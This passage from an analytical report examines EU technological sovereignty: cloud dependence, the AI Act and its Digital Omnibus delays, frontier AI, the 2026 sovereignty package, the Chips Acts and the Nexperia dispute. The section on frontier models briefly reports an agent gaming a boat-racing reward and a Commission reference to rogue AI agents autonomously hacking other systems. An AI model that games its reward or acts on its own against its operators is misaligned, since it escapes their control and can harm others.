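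The legal risk comes mainly from the provider's nationality, so storing data in Europe does not remove it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can obtain a court order for data that an American provider stores abroad. Baldoni and Di Luna point out that these authorities do not necessarily have to notify the government of the country where the data's owner is based. Chinese cloud providers must cooperate with China's intelligence agencies on request.

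Customers can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the keys themselves. But encryption does not help if a provider stops the service, a risk that Baldoni and Di Luna consider harder to reduce. In 2021, the Commission paid little attention to this risk and was more concerned with who could access the data.

According to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, a law-firm article, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals in June 2026 from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. It called the matter a misunderstanding that it expected to resolve. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so probably few European organisations depended on it. Still, the episode showed that an American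 order could cut off European users overnight, and that they had no legal remedy.

The Commission's point about profits is weaker. Foreign cloud companies earn money from European data, but their customers get a service in return, often a better or cheaper one than they could find at home. These profits may be a reason to support European industry, but they do not make anyone less secure.

### The Brussels effect and the AI Act

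If the EU cannot build the leading AI systems, it might still shape them through its rules. For this, the European Commission relied on the "Brussels effect", a term it took from a 2020 book by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Multinational firms often follow EU rules worldwide because the EU market is too large to give up and its rules are among the strictest. A firm that meets them can usually sell the same product elsewhere, which may be cheaper than making two versions.

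The Commission attributed the Brussels effect to the size of the market and the strictness of the rules. Bradford listed three further conditions. The EU must be able to enforce its rules, firms must not be able to avoid them by moving elsewhere, and it must be impractical or costly to make a separate product for Europe.

The last of these conditions matters most for AI. A developer usually trains a large model once and sells it in many countries, so rules about training are hard to confine to Europe. Rules about particular uses, such as screening job applicants, are easier to confine because a firm can change its procedures only for European customers. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models, citing uncertainty about European regulation.

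The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, five months before the foresight report, is the obvious test of the Brussels effect. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and border control, and requires labels on some AI-generated content. It also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. This is ordinary market regulation, and the Brussels effect would begin only if those companies applied the same rules outside Europe.

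The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations were due to start in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

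The most important change is a delay to the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers also delayed the requirement for machine-readable labels on AI-generated content to 2 December 2026.

The amendments weakened only parts of the act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also added new bans and gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, a larger role. ComplexDiscovery reported that the act's general start date remained 2 August 2026.

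Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules so that the necessary technical standards would be ready first, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. A law might require a system to be accurate and robust, for example, while a standard tells engineers how to measure accuracy and which tests to run. The EU was early with a broad AI law, but the standards companies need to comply with it were late, which undermines the Commission's hopes of a first-mover advantage.

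So far the evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is mixed. Several large American developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but Meta refused. South Korea has adopted an AI law with a similar category of high-impact systems, although this does not prove that it copied the EU. In the other direction, the European Parliament's research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes growing American pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. Since the main high-risk obligations will not apply until the end of 2027, it is too early to know whether companies will follow them outside the EU.

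### Frontier models, computing power and rogue agents

The 2021 report does not mention general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, or frontier models, the most capable of them. It also leaves out the computing power needed to train such models and the possibility of an AI system acting against its operators' intentions.

General-purpose models were already a visible trend. In May 2020, OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each task. The Commission could not have known how quickly such models would spread, but it could have listed them among the technologies to watch. Its proposal for the AI Act had the same gap. It sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

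The omission of computing power is harder to excuse. In 2018, OpenAI researchers had estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months. The European Commission discussed semiconductors and high-performance cloud computing in the same section as AI, but did not connect them to AI training. It stressed data instead, writing that critical technologies rely on "massive data volumes". This was true, but leaving out computing power made the EU's position look better than it was, because the EU had plenty of industrial and public data but few companies that could afford the largest training runs.

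Researchers had also warned for years that AI systems might pursue the wrong goal. In a well-known example from 2016, a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of finishing the race. In 2021 no AI system could break into a computer network on its own, so it was reasonable not to treat rogue AI as a pressing danger, but less reasonable to omit the subject from a report that looked ahead to 2050, especially one that expected non-linear change.

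The Commission's view had changed considerably by 2025. In that year's foresight report, the Commission described AI as a general-purpose technology with consequences for "every domain of human activity". It warned that AI could give more people access to advanced bioweapons and cyber capabilities once limited to governments or experts. It called for the EU to assess and reduce the risks of misuse, malfunction and misalignment in the most advanced models, and it listed superintelligence among the controversial technologies that need precautionary leadership. CADE's summary, *The EU's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, describes AI as a "turning point", which fits the change since 2021, although the Commission did not use that phrase for AI.

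The Commission also wanted frontier AI to be "safely developed in Europe", with large computing centres called AI gigafactories and more autonomy in foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. The 2021 approach had relied more on data, standards and values.

The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), adopted that November, lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among recent events, alongside Russian attacks, high energy prices, drought and wildfires. The Commission did not say which incidents it meant. It promised to strengthen cyber preparedness and planned to promote AI in health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

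### The Technological Sovereignty Package of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, the Commission presented the European Technological Sovereignty Package, its largest response to the dependencies it had described in 2021. The package consists of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy.

Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes the sums as mostly targets for mobilising money rather than public spending commitments. They include €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories.

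The European Commission's cloud and AI proposal would fund research, including on frontier AI, speed up the building of data centres to triple capacity within five to seven years, and create a common system for judging how sovereign a cloud service is. More data centres would ease the shortage of computing power, but they would not by themselves make the EU more independent, because American companies could own them and would still be subject to the CLOUD Act.

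The sovereignty system would have four levels. Public bodies would have to use at least level 1, and more sensitive work would need a higher level. Mondaq gives the main requirements and the Commission's assumptions about how much public-sector work would fall under each level except level 3, whose share is the remainder.

| Level | Main requirement | Share of public-sector work | Could American companies qualify? |
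|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU | About 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Keep staff in the EU too, and protect the service from foreign data access and sanctions | About 20% | Yes, but perhaps only by separating off their European business |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries | About 9% | Not alone, but a joint venture with an EU partner might |
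| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or its software | About 1% | No |

Member states would decide which public services need which level, so they could reach different conclusions about similar services. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the Commission would give guidance and keep a central register of approved services.

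The system gives buyers a clearer test of sovereignty than a provider's advertising. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) states that cloud providers welcomed independent audits as a way to end "sovereign-washing". Non-EU providers stressed that they wanted the European market to stay open, and some critics consider the proposal discriminatory.

Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Irion and Zuzanna Warso argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European providers grow. About 90% of public-sector work is expected to stay at levels open to American companies, which supports this criticism. European research and production would count for at most 15 of 120 points when public bodies compare bids, so a foreign company with a better price or service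 could still win most contracts.

The four levels would also do little about a sudden loss of access to a foreign AI model. A European cloud provider could keep its servers running, but its customers would still need a model good enough to replace the one they had lost. The proposed research funding is more relevant to that problem but will take years to produce results.

The act is still a proposal. Members of the European Parliament backed its general aims in November 2026, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and Mondaq considers adoption before 2027 unlikely.

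## Semiconductors: what the report proposed and what followed

Cloud services and AI models run on semiconductors, or chips, to which the Commission devoted one paragraph and a footnote in 2021.

Making a chip involves companies on several continents. Firms such as Qualcomm and Nvidia in the United States design the circuits. Factories called fabs then print the circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers, using machines built by other companies. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea run the most advanced fabs. Packaging plants, many of them in China and Southeast Asia, then cut up the wafers, test the chips and seal them in cases with electrical contacts.

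Europe is strong in chipmaking equipment, research and the less advanced chips used in cars, power supplies and sensors. It is weak in designing and making advanced processors and has little capacity for packaging chips. According to the European Commission's proposed *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips. It depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips "below 5 nanometres", an industry label for the most advanced chips, including AI chips.

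### What the Commission saw in 2021

The European Commission wrote that demand for chips was rising exponentially, that limited production capacity could put supply at risk, and that shortages could disrupt many other industries. A carmaker, for example, cannot sell a car with a chip missing, even if the chip costs a few cents and the car tens of thousands of euros. A shortage that began during the pandemic was already under way. It cut German car production to the level of 1975, according to *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), from the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor.

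The Commission also noted that the EU was home to "a crucial supplier of manufacturing equipment to all leading manufacturers". It did not name the company, which is clearly the Dutch firm ASML. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Commission treated ASML as an industrial strength and did not discuss whether the EU could use it as leverage.

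The EU lagged in next-generation processors and advanced chips, and its rivals were spending heavily. A footnote in the report gives three sums: over $200 billion in China, $450 billion in South Korea by 2030, and over $100 billion at TSMC within three years. The Commission cited no source for them. They are hard to compare because the Chinese figure refers to a state industrial plan, the South Korean one consists mostly of companies' investment plans, and TSMC is a single firm. The sums show that competing would be expensive, but not how much the EU would have to spend.

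China's plan included a goal of "70% autonomy in chip-making by 2025", which it almost certainly missed by a wide margin. The market-research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied about 17% of the Chinese chip market in 2021, and it forecast only about 21% for 2026. China's share of world chip-making capacity still rose from 11% in 2010 to 18% in 2020, and the European Court of Auditors cites a forecast of 22% for 2030. A government can therefore spend heavily and expand its industry but still fall far short of a market-share target, as the EU would also find.

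### Three remedies

The Commission proposed investment in research and development, tighter screening of foreign takeovers, and "favourable conditions across the value chain". It didn't specify these conditions, which could include subsidies, faster permits, cheaper energy or more trained engineers.

Takeover screening lets a government review a foreign purchase and block it or attach conditions. Without it, a buyer might move production and know-how abroad, or its own government might press it to cut off customers. In 2021 EU law let member states share information about such deals but did not require them to screen any. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association, describes a new regulation that would make screening mandatory for investments anywhere in the chip supply chain. Buyers would need clearance before completing a deal. The regulation still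 awaited formal adoption in May 2026. It follows the 2021 recommendation closely, but the Commission's opinions on individual deals would not be binding, so a lenient member state could still approve a purchase that worried the others.

The foresight report sets no production target for chips, although the Commission already had one. In its Digital Compass plan of March 2021, the Commission aimed for Europe to make at least 20% of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" semiconductors, by value, by 2030. The foresight report cites this plan on quantum computing but does not mention the chip target.

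### The European Chips Act and its 20% target

Von der Leyen announced the European Chips Act in her State of the Union speech on 15 September 2021, a week after the Commission adopted the foresight report. The timing does not show that the report led to the act, since the shortage had already made chips a political priority and the target came from the Digital Compass.

The Commission proposed the European Chips Act in February 2022, and it entered into force in September 2023. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the act's three pillars. Under the first, the EU funds research facilities, including pilot lines where companies can try out new manufacturing processes. The second allows governments to subsidise factories that are the "first of a kind" in the EU. Under the third, a board made up of national representatives and the Commission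 monitors supplies, and in a crisis the Commission can require certain factories to fill urgent orders first.

To double its share of world chip production to 20%, the EU has to more than double its output, because the rest of the world is expanding too. Suppose the world makes 100 units of chips and the EU makes 10. If world output doubles to 200, a 20% share is 40 units, four times what the EU made before. Belga News Agency's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors* reports a similar figure from the auditors, that the EU would have had to roughly quadruple its capacity by 2030.

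The European Court of Auditors concluded in April 2025 that the act was "very unlikely to be sufficient". It found that the Commission had made reasonable progress, especially on research facilities, but the Commission's own forecast put the EU's share at only 11.7% in 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022 according to the auditors' summary, *Key facts and findings* (2025). If world output doubled over that period, the EU's output would have to grow about 2.4 times to achieve this rise of less than two percentage points.

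An earlier strategy, from 2013, was also meant to reverse the decline in the EU's share. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but the share fell because other regions grew faster. The auditors criticised the Commission for proposing the Chips Act without first evaluating the 2013 strategy or carrying out a full impact assessment.

The EU directly managed only about 5% of the roughly €86 billion in public and private investment that the Commission expected. The rest depended on national governments and a few large companies. The auditors warned that losing one big project could significantly affect the whole strategy. In July 2025, Intel cancelled a planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Germany.

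A later Commission evaluation gives a more positive account of investment, but its outlook for the target is no better. Lotito reports that by November 2025 the Commission had approved subsidies for 11 first-of-a-kind projects worth more than €32 billion in total, and that annual investment was about five times higher than before the act. Most of the factories had not started production. The evaluation cites a projection that EU capacity will grow by 38% by 2030, about as fast as world capacity, which would leave the EU's share at roughly 8%. The auditors' figure of 11.7% is higher because it measures revenue across the supply chain rather than factory capacity.

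The AI boom has made a target based on value even less realistic. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) cites an industry forecast that world chip sales will nearly double in a year, from $796 billion in 2025 to $1.51 trillion in 2026. Much of the growth comes from AI processors and the memory chips used with them, which Europe hardly makes. The EU could meet all its carmakers' demand for chips and still lose market share because data centres elsewhere were buying more AI chips.

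A share of world production is therefore a poor measure of security, because it does not show which chips European industry needs or how long a factory could keep running if one supplier stopped delivering. The foresight report's lack of a target for production share was not necessarily a weakness, but the report offered no better measure.

### The proposed revision

The Commission proposed a replacement law, Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026 as part of its technological sovereignty package. It would keep the three pillars but do more to create demand for European chips. The first act mainly helped companies build factories, which are of little use if European customers keep buying their chips elsewhere. Under the proposal, public buyers of equipment for essential services could consider security of supply as well as price, and the Commission would help chip users combine their orders.

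The evidence for this change is thin. Lotito points out that the Commission's survey of industrial users received only seven responses and the evaluation contains no systematic estimate of future European demand. Asking what customers will buy before subsidising a factory is sensible, but the Commission still lacks a detailed answer.

Other changes would speed up permits and extend first-of-a-kind support to design, materials, equipment and packaging. The European Commission also wants the EU's first plant to combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging, partly to make AI chips. Pilot production might begin between 2030 and 2033, too late to contribute much to the 2030 target.

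The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* warns that the EU risks attempting "too much with too little" again. It argues that advanced chips match neither Europe's present abilities nor its needs, and that the EU should build on its existing strengths. This argument is persuasive for today's car and machinery makers but less so for AI, because the EU plans to build many more data centres, which need advanced processors.

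Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the proposal. It is before Parliament's industry committee, and national ministers debated it on 24 September 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026). The European Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians, adopted its opinion on 2 December. In *Chips Act 2.0*, the Committee calls for simpler procedures and less paperwork for companies.

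### Autonomy or indispensability?

The argument over targets reflects a disagreement about what makes a region secure. A region can seek autonomy by making what it needs, or indispensability by making what others cannot do without, which gives them a reason not to cut off its supplies.

The main advantage of autonomy is that it works whatever causes a disruption. A European factory can keep supplying European customers during a trade dispute, an earthquake in Taiwan or a war. Its drawback is cost. The auditors consider total autonomy in chips impossible, and even a very large fab would need foreign materials, software and equipment.

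Indispensability is cheaper because the EU can build on companies it already has, such as ASML. In September 2025 all 27 member states signed a declaration that called the 20% target "unrealistic and too broad" and named indispensability as one of three aims, alongside prosperity and resilience.

But leverage works only against someone who can be deterred, so ASML's position would not help if an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan. The leverage is also slow to take effect, because a chipmaker that already owns ASML's machines can keep using them for some time after new sales stop. Using it gives customers a reason to develop their own machines, as China is trying to do. The EU also does not control this leverage alone. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the United States has influence because the machines contain American technology.

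In *Autonomy or Indispensability?*, Teer, Bosticco and Calcara (2025) consulted fifty people from industry, government and think tanks about four scenarios for 2035. They rejected full autonomy as unrealistic and undesirable, but found that indispensability without any autonomy would leave Europe exposed to outside events. They recommend "Allied Autonomy, European Indispensability", relying on trusted partners for much of what Europe lacks while strengthening the products that others need from Europe. This seems the most workable option, provided that the partners remain trustworthy, though Teer and colleagues mention President Trump's threats over Nvidia's AI chips.

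### The Nexperia dispute

A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, tested these ideas in autumn 2025. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips in huge quantities, and most carmakers use them. A Chinese consortium bought the company in 2017, and the Chinese electronics group Wingtech later took control. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Hamburg but sends most of its European output to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging.

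On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to give itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared losing production and know-how to China. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder, as Nexperia's chief executive. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Within weeks Honda had stopped a car factory in Mexico, and the German supplier Bosch had cut working hours. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

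Tighter takeover screening might have prevented part of this. A review in 2017 could have blocked the sale, and the Dutch government would not have needed an emergency law to deal with the owner eight years later. But screening applies when a company changes hands, so the new EU rules would do little about existing owners. The Dongguan plant is a separate problem, because it dates from when the Dutch company Philips owned the business, and China could have stopped its exports whoever owned Nexperia. The Commission's 2021 proposal concerned foreign control of factories in Europe, not European companies' reliance on factories abroad.

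Other countries' dependence on European suppliers did not protect the EU either. China imposed the ban despite ASML's importance, perhaps because Dutch export controls already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Nexperia had some leverage because the Dongguan plant needed wafers from Europe. The company stopped sending them in late October, but this also reduced the supply of finished chips to European customers.

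A limited kind of autonomy would have helped carmakers more, with larger stocks and a second place to package ordinary chips, in Europe or in a friendly country. Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines could not quickly replace the one in Dongguan. An advanced fab for AI processors would have made no difference. The proposed support for packaging is closer to what was missing, but it is for first-of-a-kind projects. A plant for cheap, familiar chips may struggle to qualify.

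The dispute continues in the courts. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and others, according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (*Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the accusation.

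In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), from another Chinese state outlet, Global Times, reports that Wingtech will appeal and considers the ruling to have no legal effect in China. The court can decide who runs Nexperia in the Netherlands, but it cannot in practice make the Dongguan factory ship chips to Europe.
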